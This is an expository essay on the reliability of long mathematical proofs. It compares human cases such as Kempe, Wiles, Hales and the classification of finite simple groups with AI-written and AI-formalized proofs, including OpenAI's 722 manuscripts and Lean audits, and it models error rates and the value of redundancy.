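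If most of the risk is in a few claims, readers could use their time better by concentrating on them. In the earlier example with 50 novel steps, raising the detection rate for those steps alone from 60% to 96% would reduce the chance of an undetected flaw from 86% to 65%. But readers have to know which steps these are. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee tried searching for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then asking another model whether each claim was essential and unsupported. All five claims this method flagged were real problems, but it flagged none in four of the eight proofs. In those proofs the model had mostly used genuine theorems where they did not apply, without any phrase that would alert a reader.

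A proof can fail because a step is missing, even if every written step is correct. On another First Proof problem, an AI model had to smooth out a surface made of flat pieces. It showed correctly that this was possible near each corner, but never checked that the separate smoothings fitted together. A flaw rate for written steps can't account for such a gap, and a reader who checks the proof line by line may not notice it.

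## What happened to very long proofs

Nearly all measured error rates come from proofs of a few pages or less. For proofs of hundreds of pages, the evidence is a handful of cases that mathematicians argued over in public, and one large release of AI papers. A short proof whose error readers missed for years is a useful comparison.

### Kempe's eight pages

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour. Alfred Kempe, a London barrister and mathematician, published a proof in 1879. It was about eight pages long, and mathematicians believed it for 11 years.

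Kempe used the fact that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. He removed such a country, coloured the rest of the map and put the country back. Colouring it is difficult only if its neighbours already use all four colours. In that case he freed a colour by choosing a connected block of, say, red and green countries and swapping the two colours throughout the block, which never gives neighbouring countries the same colour. The method works when the country has four neighbours.

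The mistake is in the case of five neighbours. Suppose they are, in order around the country, red, blue, yellow, blue and green. To free blue, Kempe had to recolour both blue neighbours, so he turned the first green by swapping blue and green in its block, and the second red by swapping blue and red in its block. He had shown that either swap was safe by itself. But a green country in the first block may border a red country in the second, and making both swaps turns both countries blue. Making the swaps one after the other does not help, because the first swap can change which countries belong to the second block.

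In 1890 Percy Heawood showed that Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was flawed by giving a map of 25 countries on which its procedure fails. Kempe agreed and could not repair the proof. Peter Guthrie Tait had published a different short proof in 1880, which also lasted 11 years before Julius Petersen found it faulty. Heawood used Kempe's method to show that five colours are enough, and in 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem using Kempe's colour swaps and a great deal of computer calculation.

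Any mathematician could have read Kempe's paper in an afternoon, so length did not protect the error.

### Wiles's 200 pages

Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Barry Mazur, the journal editor, divided the manuscript of about 200 pages among six referees. One of them, Nick Katz, had noticed nothing wrong in Wiles's lectures, but he found a flaw in August while going through his part line by line.

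Wiles had reduced the theorem to finding an upper bound on the size of an algebraic object called a Selmer group. To get the bound, he had extended a recent method of Victor Kolyvagin and Matthias Flach, but the extension did not work in all the cases he needed. When he made the problem public in December, he said the reduction was correct and only the final bound was incomplete. For months neither he nor his former student Richard Taylor could complete it. In September 1994 Wiles realised that an approach he had abandoned years earlier would work in place of the faulty one. The proof was published in 1995 as a 109-page paper, with a 20-page companion paper by Taylor and Wiles.

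Ordinary refereeing found the flaw, though with far more effort than most papers receive. Each referee had only a section to check, which limits fatigue, and all of them knew that the result would be front-page news. The flaw was also in the newest part of the argument, where an experienced referee would look hardest. But for a year after Katz discovered it, nobody could say whether it was repairable.

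### Hales's proof and its twelve referees

The Kepler conjecture states that no packing of equal spheres fills more of space than a pyramid of stacked oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. It consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs, data and results.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Hales's proof to a panel of 12 referees. After about four years, the head of the panel, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy". The journal published the proof in 2005. Hales wanted more than 99% certainty, so he organised a formal proof, which he and his collaborators completed in 2014.

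The referees had found no fatal flaw, and the proof contained none. They stopped because the work was too much for them. The 99% figure was an expert judgement that nobody could have calculated from the share of the proof they had checked. If the unchecked parts had been as error-prone as the rest of the literature, 99% would have been too high.

Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture was sound, though it was longer than an earlier, unsuccessful one. Wu-Yi Hsiang published the earlier proof, which ran to about 90 pages, in 1993. Specialists, including Hales, objected that several of its key claims had no acceptable proof. Hsiang defended it, but other mathematicians did not accept it.

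### The missing part of the classification

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers. The classification theorem states that each of them belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, which runs to more than 10,000 pages.

Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in 1983 that it was complete. He was mistaken about one part, which concerned quasithin groups. These are, roughly, groups too small in a technical sense for the general methods to work. Geoffrey Mason had written about 800 pages on them but had neither finished nor published the manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith eventually proved this part afresh in two volumes totalling 1,221 pages, published in 2004.

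For about two decades, mathematicians used a theorem whose proof was missing a part longer than most books. Even a careful line-by-line reading of the published papers would not have exposed an error in that part, because its steps had not been published. To find the gap, a reader had to know how hundreds of papers fitted together and notice that one was missing. Aschbacher and Smith found no new simple groups, so the theorem did not change.

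Another gap arose because mathematicians had miscalculated the size of an auxiliary group attached to M22, one of the 26 exceptions. The proof therefore left out a case, which Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon supplied only in 2008. The omission was small and in a routine part of the work, but it lasted longer than the quasithin gap.

### Masullo's 940 pages

The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of the zeta function, except some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The generalized Riemann hypothesis makes the same claim for a larger class of functions called L-functions. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions.

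A few hours later, Ravi Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted a draft by Alessandro Masullo that claims to prove the generalized hypothesis and was written without AI. Vakil, a Stanford professor and president of the American Mathematical Society, said that his colleague Brian Conrad had been studying the draft closely for months and had given extensive feedback, and that it looked good so far. They had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text and to consult more experts before announcing anything.

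Masullo had worked on the proof for 12 years, according to 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026), a Chinese news report. He considered the main ideas complete and many chapters mature, but he and Conrad knew that scattered gaps remained.

*黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet APPSO, outlines Masullo's argument. Over more than 300 pages, Masullo develops an approach from John Tate's doctoral thesis, which expresses the zeta function through integrals. In 1998 Alain Connes used related ideas to derive a formula connecting primes with zeros, but it covered only finitely many primes. Masullo divides the calculation up prime by prime and argues that all but finitely many pieces contribute nothing, which would reduce the problem to the case Connes had handled. He then measures the functions involved so coarsely that only zeros in a narrow strip around the line 1/2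 can affect the result. Since he can make the strip as narrow as he likes, he concludes that no zeros lie off the line.

Much of the draft is probably not new mathematics. theHigherGeometer (2026), who has worked extensively on the material in the last appendix, thought its hundred or so pages could be cut drastically because category theorists and topologists would find a lot of them standard.

About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had told him about problems they had found with the help of different AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). He said that these would have to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof, according to the news agency IANS (2026). On 23 November, Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quoted Conrad as saying that the manuscript was "undergoing major revision" and that experts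 could not yet judge whether the method succeeds. As of late November 2026, the proof had been neither accepted nor refuted.

The comparison between eight hours and several months is uneven, so it may overstate the advantage of AI readers. Conrad was one person helping an author improve a draft. Once the draft was public, any number of people could give it to several models at once with instructions to find mistakes. Masullo and Conrad may also have already known about some of the problems reported.

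It is also unclear how serious the reported errors in Masullo's draft are, and people still have to judge which ones matter. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), writes that people sent him AI analyses of the draft. He did not simply accept them, because in his experience ChatGPT often presents easily fixed errors as serious objections. He doubts the proof for other reasons, but adds that he could be wrong.

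Alpöge's proof does not settle the matter, since a flawed proof can still have a true conclusion. His archive contains about 17.4 million lines of Lean, and he said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof the next day, although mathematicians will take far longer to understand it. Months of work by an expert were not enough to check Masullo's draft, which is less than 1% as long as those written versions.

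### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Famous proofs usually appear one at a time, and each gets different treatment. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is closer to an experiment, because one unreleased model produced 722 manuscripts on 372 problems and OpenAI published them all together. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company described a procedure for revising papers and promised to add more Lean proofs as they became available.

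The first three withdrawals came within 24 hours of release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others. One of the withdrawn papers is about Weil classes on eight-dimensional abelian varieties, which are connected with the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry.

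Many sign errors, in which a plus should be a minus or the reverse, are harmless, but some destroy an argument. For example, n² − 1 is never prime when n is greater than 2, because it equals (n − 1)(n + 1). Suppose an author relies on this, but the correct expression is n² + 1. That does not factor in the same way, and it is prime when n is 4 or 6, so the argument cannot be saved. A reader might miss the error partly because the step is easy.

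OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts in the first few days. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report in the Chinese financial press, lists the changes as repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and an update to one outdated citation. So not all 14 had flawed proofs. A company spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI corrects errors promptly where it can and otherwise withdraws the paper.

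None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. About 45% of the 722 papers did, so the withdrawal rate among the roughly 397 without it was 0.76%. Leech and colleagues counted only complete Lean proofs, which 42% of the papers had. By that count, about 419 papers were without one, and the rate was 0.72%. Counting papers whose code does not cover the main theorem as unformalized would also change the rate little.

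This rate is a lower bound on the share of these papers with fatal flaws, for several reasons:

- It reflects one day of reading, which is far too little to cover the whole release.
- Readers probably started with the most famous problems, and some papers may have had no outside reader at all.
- OpenAI withdrew a paper only if it could not be fixed, so repaired flaws don't count.
- Flawed proofs of true theorems are especially hard to spot.

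All three withdrawals, however, trace back to one sign error, so an estimate of how often the model makes a fatal mistake of its own would start from one case in 397, or 0.25%. Both this figure and the withdrawal rate could easily be several times too low or too high as predictions for the next such release.

The withdrawals are weak evidence that Lean filtered out the bad papers, though it may have done so. If three separate errors had occurred in random papers, all three would have missed the papers with Lean code about 17% of the time. Since there was only one error, and it affected related papers, the chance is closer to 55%. There is also a selection effect, because a flawed proof cannot be formalized as it stands. If OpenAI tried to formalize some papers and failed, the ones left without code will include more than their share of flawed proofs.

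Five weeks later, on 12 November, Xena still put the number of withdrawals at three. Either few papers have fatal flaws or people have been slow to read them, and it is hard to tell which from outside. Smaller mistakes are certainly more common than the withdrawals suggest, since Liu's team found some in every OpenAI preprint it examined.

The withdrawals also show how an error can spread between papers. The release has nearly two manuscripts for each problem, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an online catalogue, groups selected papers into families, including 73 theoretical computer science papers in 40 families. Related papers often share a construction or cite each other's theorems. The model's 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, which asks whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other results from the release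 that nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote about it. If each of the three papers independently had a 5% chance of a fatal flaw, the whole proof would have a 14% chance of containing one. A referee who read only the 62 pages could reduce that to about 10% at best.

One of the longest papers they describe, at 199 pages, proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which was a sensational result until a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded it in November. The paper came with a Lean proof, and somebody outside the company repeated the check. The formal statement is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Although the paper is more than three times as long as the one on Hilbert's tenth problem, a reader had much less reason to worry that it was wrong.

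### Length or attention

Arranged by length, the main human cases do not form a tidy pattern.

| Proof | Length | Who checked it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe, four colours | 8 pages | Ordinary readers | Refuted after 11 years |
| Wiles, Fermat's Last Theorem | About 200 pages | Six referees, with a section each | Flaw found after two months, repaired a year later |
| Hales, Kepler conjecture | About 250 pages and 3 GB of computer files | Twelve referees for about four years | No fatal flaw, but the referees could not finish |
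| Mason, quasithin groups | About 800 pages | A few specialists | Never finished; replaced 21 years after the announcement |
| Masullo, generalized Riemann hypothesis | 940 pages | One expert for months, then readers using AI | Problems reported within about eight hours; under revision |

The flaw in the shortest proof in the table went undetected for far longer than the one in Wiles's proof. This does not mean that short proofs are less reliable, because which errors are known depends at least as much on where people looked as on where the errors are. Important problems attract more readers, who find more flaws. Wiles's proof had six referees where an ordinary paper has one, and people were running AI models on Masullo's draft within hours. The same flaw as Wiles's in an obscure 200-page paper might still be undetected today.

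Fame also affects which cases get discussed. Few people outside the subject hear of a long proof that experts check without incident. Walter Feit and John Thompson's 255-page paper of 1963, one of the foundations of the classification of finite simple groups, has stood up well, but it seldom features in discussions of whether long proofs can be trusted. Without a list of all long proofs, including the uneventful ones, nobody can work out what share fail.

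Journals' published corrections are too incomplete to serve as such a list. Mathematicians have rarely studied their errors in this way, and *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* finds little beyond anecdotes on how often published proofs are wrong or which methods make errors less common. The philosopher Haim Gaifman, whom it quotes, wrote in 2004 that small groups of experts notice most of the errors and that many go unheeded. Authors also sometimes correct a paper quietly. A count of corrections would therefore measure how many errors people found and were willing to announce. The count would probably be higher for long papers even if they had no more errors per page, because they have more pages.

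There are also many anecdotes about errors in short proofs. Robert Carmichael did not realise that his proof of a conjecture about Euler's totient function was wrong until two readers of his 1914 textbook questioned it. Kelley's faulty proof of the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem was half a page long. These cases are compatible with longer proofs being flawed more often, because there are so many more short proofs that even a low rate of flaws will produce many examples.

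The cases better support the claim that people are more likely to stop checking before they finish as proofs get longer. Hales's referees gave up after four years. Too few people could follow the work on quasithin groups to ensure that somebody completed it. Conrad spent months on Masullo's draft and was still giving feedback when it became public. In the formula for undetected flaws, incomplete checking lowers the detection rate d instead of raising the flaw rate p. The risk still grows with length, but more readers, or faster ones, could offset it.

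Errors have occurred in both new and routine parts of proofs. Wiles's flaw was in a new extension of a recent method, as supporters of mechanical checking would expect. Kempe's colour swaps were also new, and the idea was good, but he applied it twice where it worked only once. The miscalculation about M22 and OpenAI's sign error were in routine work. Referees who go straight to the most original part of a long proof are likely to find flaws like Wiles's and miss errors in the routine steps.

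OpenAI's release would allow a proper test of whether longer papers are more likely to have fatal flaws. One model wrote all the papers at about the same time, so differences between authors would not affect the comparison. Researchers could randomly sample short and long papers, regardless of how famous the problems are, and have readers spend the same time on each page. If 1% of the short papers and 10% of the long ones had fatal flaws, readers who caught them all would find about one flawed paper in a sample of 100 short ones and ten in a sample of 100 long ones. Three withdrawals in a day, all from the same mistake, are far too few to reveal a difference of that size.

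## What formalization has found in accepted proofs

Formalizing a published proof audits it, because the formalizer has to justify even the steps that a referee would accept as plausible. Any flaw found this way is one that readers missed during the usual checks.

When a formalizer can't verify a step, the text may have left out a routine detail, the formal version may contain a slip, or the original step may be wrong. A counterexample to the step shows that it is wrong. Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a post on his blog, Xena. He needed an account of finite flat group schemes for his formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, so he had AI models write one, which he read through. He then gave it to Logos, which had a formalization tool. By the next day, Logos had an explicit counterexample to one of the claims, an error Buzzard had missed.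 That text was new and had no other readers, but formalizers have found similar mistakes in papers that people had used for decades.

### Projects led by people

Flyspeck, Hales's project to formalize his proof of the Kepler conjecture, found no fatal flaw. The original proof relied on a computer-generated list of graphs describing how spheres might be arranged in a counterexample. If a graph had been missing, the proof could have missed a counterexample. In 2006 Tobias Nipkow and colleagues formally proved that the list was complete and cut it from 5,128 graphs to 2,771. Hales and his collaborators published errata to the original proof in 2010, and all the errors were repairable.

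Hales rewrote much of the geometry in his 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture before formalizing it, using a way of dividing up space that Christian Marchal had suggested. The finished formal proof therefore does not check the 1998 text line by line, and it would not have revealed a flaw in a passage that Hales discarded.

In December 2020, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze challenged Lean users to formalize a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen about liquid vector spaces. He thought it might be his most important theorem, but he was not completely sure of the proof and doubted that many people had studied the details. A team led by Johan Commelin checked the hardest part in about six months and finished the formalization in July 2022.

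The team found only small imprecisions in Scholze's proof, though one worried him for a day. It concerned a measure of size defined, roughly, as the length of the shortest vector in a collection. Such a collection may have no shortest vector, just as there is no smallest number among 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Fixing this required only minor changes. Scholze thought that people checking the proof informally would probably have overlooked the problem.

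The Morse lemma states that in a hyperbolic space, where all triangles are thin, a path that is never much longer than necessary stays close to the shortest route between its ends. In 2013 Vladimir Shchur published a sharp estimate of how close. When Sébastien Gouëzel tried to formalize the proof in Isabelle, he found a gap that was more than a missing detail, since the published argument did not establish the main theorem. He and Shchur closed the gap together, so the theorem stands, and in 2019 they published a correction with a formal proof by Gouëzel.

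An older error turned up during the work on Fermat's Last Theorem that Buzzard leads. Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández were formalizing the theory of divided powers, which provides a substitute for xⁿ/n! in number systems where dividing by n! is impossible. They found a faulty lemma in the 1960s work by Norbert Roby that they were following. Crystalline cohomology, a major tool in number theory, is built on divided powers. Buzzard described the episode in December 2024, and New Scientist reported that the error was soon fixed. Wheeler (2024), in "Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof", saw it as support for a long-standing argument that formalization exposes unnoticed errors.

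The flaw had lasted about 60 years in a widely used theory. As with Roos's theorem, someone would probably have found a more harmful error sooner.

The most damaging of these errors was in physics. The two-Higgs-doublet model adds a second Higgs field to the standard theory of particles. The model makes sense only if its potential energy has a lower limit. In 2006 Markos Maniatis and three colleagues published a widely cited test for this. In 2026 Joseph Tooby-Smith tried to formalize the test in Lean and found an error that invalidated the paper's main theorem.

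The original argument looked at how the potential behaves as the fields grow in each direction. A simpler function shows why that isn't enough:

f(x, y) = (y − x²)² − x²

Along every straight line from the origin, f eventually increases without bound. On the line y = x, for example, it equals x⁴ − 2x³. But on the curve y = x² the first term vanishes, leaving −x², which has no lower bound. The function would pass a check of every direction, although it fails the requirement.

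This flaw invalidates the theorem as stated, but it matters only in borderline cases. If the fourth-degree part of the potential is positive in every direction, the potential has a lower limit, so the flaw doesn't affect physicists who use that stricter condition. The paper was one of the first in physics that anyone had tried to formalize, so the error is some reason to worry about the others. Still, physicists don't usually check proofs as mathematicians do, and one paper is little evidence about mathematics journals.

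### Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

The projects led by people took months or years, but in August 2026 AI agents running Anthropic's model Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, they followed the 1995 exposition of Wiles and Taylor's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor. Buzzard writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the result seems to follow the early literature faithfully and that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the mathematics from it. He was already 99.9% sure that the proof was right, and most number theorists were 100% sure.

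Anthropic's account reports no errors in the published sources, only mistakes by the agents. One agent's calculation contradicted a proposition in Ken Ribet's 1990 paper, but when the agent rechecked its work, it found that it had overlooked a twist. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had handled only by argument. Agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early.

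This is good evidence that the main line of the 1995 proof has no fatal flaw, but weaker evidence about the papers it relies on. The agents proved the theorems of Barry Mazur, of Ribet, and of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell only in the special cases they needed. An error in the general proof of one of these theorems could easily lie outside those cases. The agents also took a different route from Buzzard's project, which follows a more modern proof, so the two projects check partly different sets of papers.

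Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of the Lean code with the source papers. One agent reported differences and a second tried to refute them. Many intermediate results differed from the sources in scope or wording. For instance, Darmon, Diamond and Taylor define a modular elliptic curve geometrically, while the Lean version requires two lists of coefficients to match. Asher did not find a formal proof connecting the two descriptions. None of the differences he investigated established an error in the literature, but he compared only selected passages and could have missed one.

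A formalizer can also avoid a flaw without noticing or recording it. On the third day, an agent learned that a claim behind its planned proof was false. It dropped the plan and noted that the result might still be provable by another method. The false claim was the agent's own, but agents could treat a false claim in a paper the same way. About five hours after the agents finished the part based on Mazur's work, one of them had to read back through the formal statements to work out which of his arguments they had used. Anthropic removed the agents' notes from the code before releasing it, because the notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. If any of them recorded a problem in a source, that record is not in the released code.

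### Axiom's audit of the classification

The company Axiom kept a better record. On 26 October 2026 it released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues state in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the formal proof follows the original, first-generation proof. Their website has a page of errata.

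Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports 34 major logical discrepancies. The most serious was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important part of the classification. Much of the classification relies on studying involutions, elements that undo themselves when applied twice. The elements that commute with an involution form a smaller group, which is harder to analyse if it contains a certain kind of subgroup with an odd number of elements. The theorem identifies the simple groups in which this happens.

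Walter's argument depended on the claim that a certain construction never leads out of a given class of groups. The group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample. It comes from 2 × 2 matrices over a number system with 49 elements and has 58,800 elements, far fewer than the roughly 8 × 10⁵³ in the Monster, the largest of the 26 exceptional groups. The claim stood for 40 years even though the counterexample was not especially exotic.

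Axiom repaired the proof with help from Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who have spent decades writing a revised version of the classification. They proved a new theorem, "Preservation of simple tops", starting from a theory Solomon developed in 1976. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) reports that the agents helped construct the new result as well as finding the error. In *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026), the mathematician John Cook writes that the original proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

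Whether the flaw was fatal depends on how much of Walter's method a repair must keep. Cureton and colleagues describe their repair as an alternative route, so it is reasonable to count the flaw as fatal to his argument, although the theorem and the classification both stand. In November, Xena had not heard of anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups. But the finding doesn't depend on all of Axiom's definitions being right, because group theorists can check a counterexample like PSL₂(49) without Lean.

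### What rate of fatal flaws is plausible

| Source proof | Worst flaw reported | Undetected for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | Errors listed in the 2010 errata | Up to 12 years | Repaired |
| Liquid vector spaces | A shortest vector that may not exist | About a year | Repaired with minor changes |
| Morse lemma | Gap in the proof of the main theorem | About 5 years | Repaired |
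| Divided powers | Faulty lemma | About 60 years | Repaired |
| Two-Higgs-doublet model | Invalid main theorem | 20 years | Fatal to the theorem as stated |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | None | Not applicable | Theorem confirmed |
| Classification of finite simple groups | False claim in Walter's proof | 40 years | Theorem proved another way |

Several of the cases in this table are well known only because somebody found a flaw, so its one false theorem in seven proofs is not a reliable estimate of the rate among accepted proofs. If Shchur's proof had been correct, few people outside his field would have heard that Gouëzel had formalized it.

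Lists of successful formalizations are biased in the other direction. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists landmark theorems that people have formalized, including the four-colour theorem and the Feit–Thompson theorem. Such a list can only contain true theorems, because nobody can finish a formal proof of a false statement in a sound system. A project that ran into a fatal flaw would have stopped or changed its goal, and nobody keeps a full list of abandoned projects.

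A list drawn up in advance avoids this problem. About 20 years ago, the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk began tracking progress on formalizing 100 famous theorems. A false theorem would have remained unformalized. Fermat's Last Theorem was the last to be formalized, so all 100 are true. If 3% of such theorems were false, the chance of all 100 being true would be less than 5%. But these are some of the best-known theorems in mathematics. Many have several proofs, and formalizers could choose any of them. The list therefore suggests that false theorems are rare among famous results, but it can't show how often published proofs are flawed.

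The classification is more informative about published proofs, because its literature was also fixed in advance and the formal proof followed it. If Walter's flaw was the only fatal one, the rate was about one in 500 articles. Because that is a single case, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 20,000 to one in 90. Even if all 34 major discrepancies were fatal and in different articles, which is very unlikely, the rate would be about 7%.

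At a rate of one fatal flaw per 15,000 pages, a 300-page proof would have about a 2% chance of containing one, or about 10% at the upper end of the plausible range. Its chance of containing at least one major discrepancy would be about 50%. Both rough estimates assume that flaws are spread evenly and independently, so they are too high if flaws cluster, as they do in AI proofs.

The real rate of fatal flaws in the classification papers may be higher, since agents could have replaced some faulty arguments without reporting them. The rate is probably higher still in papers that fewer people have used. George Bergman's reviews reported incorrect results in 13% of papers, although some of those may have needed only a small correction. These figures don't measure how often AI systems make fatal mistakes, because people wrote all the source proofs.

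Buzzard expects formalization to reach less secure parts of the literature soon. He is worried about the Langlands program, a large network of theorems and conjectures connecting number theory with other fields. Some papers in the program rely on results that are "known to the experts" but may have no published proof. An audit of this work could turn up more missing arguments than false ones.

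## Whether modular structure and redundancy contain errors

Mathematicians repaired most of the flaws that formalization found in accepted proofs, often by changing one lemma and leaving the rest of the proof alone. Dividing a proof into lemmas makes errors easier to find and repair, but does not by itself make the proof more likely to be correct.

### Lemmas in series and in parallel

Dividing a proof into lemmas does not by itself reduce the risk of error if the theorem needs every lemma, because the same steps all have to be right. The 1,000-step proof from the basic formula, in which each step has a 0.001 chance of containing an undetected flaw, could be split into ten lemmas of 100 steps each. The proof of each lemma would be sound with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 0.905. All ten would be sound with probability 0.905¹⁰, or 0.368, so the risk of a flaw would still be 63%.

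Now suppose that each lemma has a second 100-step proof, with flaws independent of those in the first. The lemma stands if either proof is sound. Both proofs are flawed with probability 0.095², or about 0.009. The chance that all ten lemmas have at least one sound proof is (1 − 0.009)¹⁰, or 0.913, so the risk falls to about 9%.

Here the division into lemmas does help. Two independent proofs of the whole theorem, with no lemmas in common, would also take 2,000 steps, but both would be flawed 40% of the time (0.632²). If the proofs share lemma statements, a flaw in one proof of lemma 3 and a flaw in one proof of lemma 8 do no harm, because each lemma still has a sound proof. With 100 lemmas of ten steps, each proved twice, the risk that some lemma has no sound proof would be about 1%. For n steps in m lemmas, with a rate q of undetected flaws per step, this risk is roughly (nq)²/m as long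 as the chance of a flaw in any one proof of a lemma is small.

In practice, the second proof of a lemma is rarely this independent of the first. If the two proofs of each lemma shared 20 of their 100 steps, the overall risk would be 23% instead of 9%. Proofs that share a construction can fail together, as three of OpenAI's papers did in October because of one sign error. Very short lemmas also tend to have only one natural proof, which limits how much an author gains by splitting a theorem into smaller pieces.

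A second proof mainly protects against bad proofs of true lemmas. If a lemma is false, both proofs must be flawed, however different they look, but the second gives readers another chance to find a flaw. If a reader has an independent 90% chance of catching the fatal flaw in each proof, a false lemma goes undetected 10% of the time with one proof and 1% of the time with two.

### Testing a lemma's statement

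Readers can test a lemma without reading its proof. Suppose an author claims as a lemma that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n ≥ 0. A reader can try a few values, and this takes the same work whether the supposed proof is half a page or 50 pages long.

The same lemma shows how the test can fail. The formula gives primes for every n from 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A reader who stopped at 20 would have become more confident in a false statement. In abstract subjects, even one example may be hard to work out. The counterexample to Walter's claim in the classification of finite simple groups was a fairly ordinary group, yet nobody tried it for 40 years.

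Builders of AI systems have adopted the method. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes how Rethlas uses examples and counterexamples while it searches for a proof, and how another system, Ansatz, stores counterexamples alongside facts and plans so that it can use them on later problems. However, Ansatz and Danus both accept intermediate claims when a language model approves them, without a formal check. The main theorem in Danus's combinatorics run depended on 499 accepted results. If each independently had a 0.1% chance of being false, there would be a 39% chance that at least one was. The dependency graph doesn't identify a false result, though it shows what to remove once somebody finds one.

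### Repairs that leave the statement alone

*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compares a theorem to a function in a computer program. Other parts of the program depend on what the function does, not how it does it, and later proofs likewise depend only on a theorem's statement. For example, Mathlib constructs the real numbers from sequences of fractions, but outside a few files it uses only their basic properties, such as the rules of arithmetic, so somebody could replace the construction without disturbing anything else. A mathematician can replace a faulty proof in the same way if the theorem's statement is true.

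In August 2026 an audit of an OpenAI proof seemed to have found an error of this local kind. The proof was about games in which a referee sends one question to each of two players and decides from their answers whether they win. The players cannot communicate, but they may share an entangled quantum state. MathWorld's *Quantum Parallel Repetition* explains that in the repeated version they play n independent copies and must win every one. If they cannot be sure of winning one copy, they should rarely win all n when n is large, but this is hard to prove because they see all their questions before answering. The computer scientist Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that the chance of winning every copy falls at least polynomially with n. OpenAI's model proved that it falls exponentially.

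One lemma in the proof selects a set D of copies and looks at the others, given that the players have won every copy in D. Its condition is that their average chance of losing one of the other copies is greater than some number δ:

(1/(n − |D|)) Σ P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) > δ

Here the sum is over every copy i outside D, |D| is the number of copies in D, W_D means that the players win every copy in D, and the bar over Wᵢ means that they lose copy i. The auditors read a version without the bar, so the condition was about the chance of winning. They reported that the author had reversed the condition, and the formula without the bar even had a counterexample.

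*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an objection that the reviewers withdrew because it rested on a text extraction error. The original paper had a bar in the formula, but software dropped it while extracting text from the PDF. The reviewers' mathematics was sound but addressed the wrong formula, and OpenAI's proof needed no repair.

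*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes errors that were repaired without changing the theorem's conclusion. The theorem is used to prove MIP* = RE, a result about what a referee can verify by questioning players who share entanglement. Because of a misprint, the theorem required only that a parameter k be at least md, where m and d are two other parameters, but a later stage of the proof needs k to be at least 400md. The formalizers corrected this and several other flaws.

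The theorem's conditions did change, though, so the repair was not entirely local. If md is 50, the printed theorem covers k = 50, but the corrected one requires k to be at least 20,000. Anyone who has used the theorem has to check that their k is large enough. Voevodsky likewise replaced a lemma with a weaker one and had to check that it was enough for every application. Checking a changed statement takes more work when people have used the result more often.

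The same formalizers also improved the theorem by changing only one part of its proof. The printed proof used a general inequality twice to combine its results, and each use introduced a square root into the error bound. They replaced it with a sharper inequality that holds for the measurements used in the proof, and left the main inductive argument unchanged. This improved an exponent in the error bound from 1/40,000 to 1/8,192.

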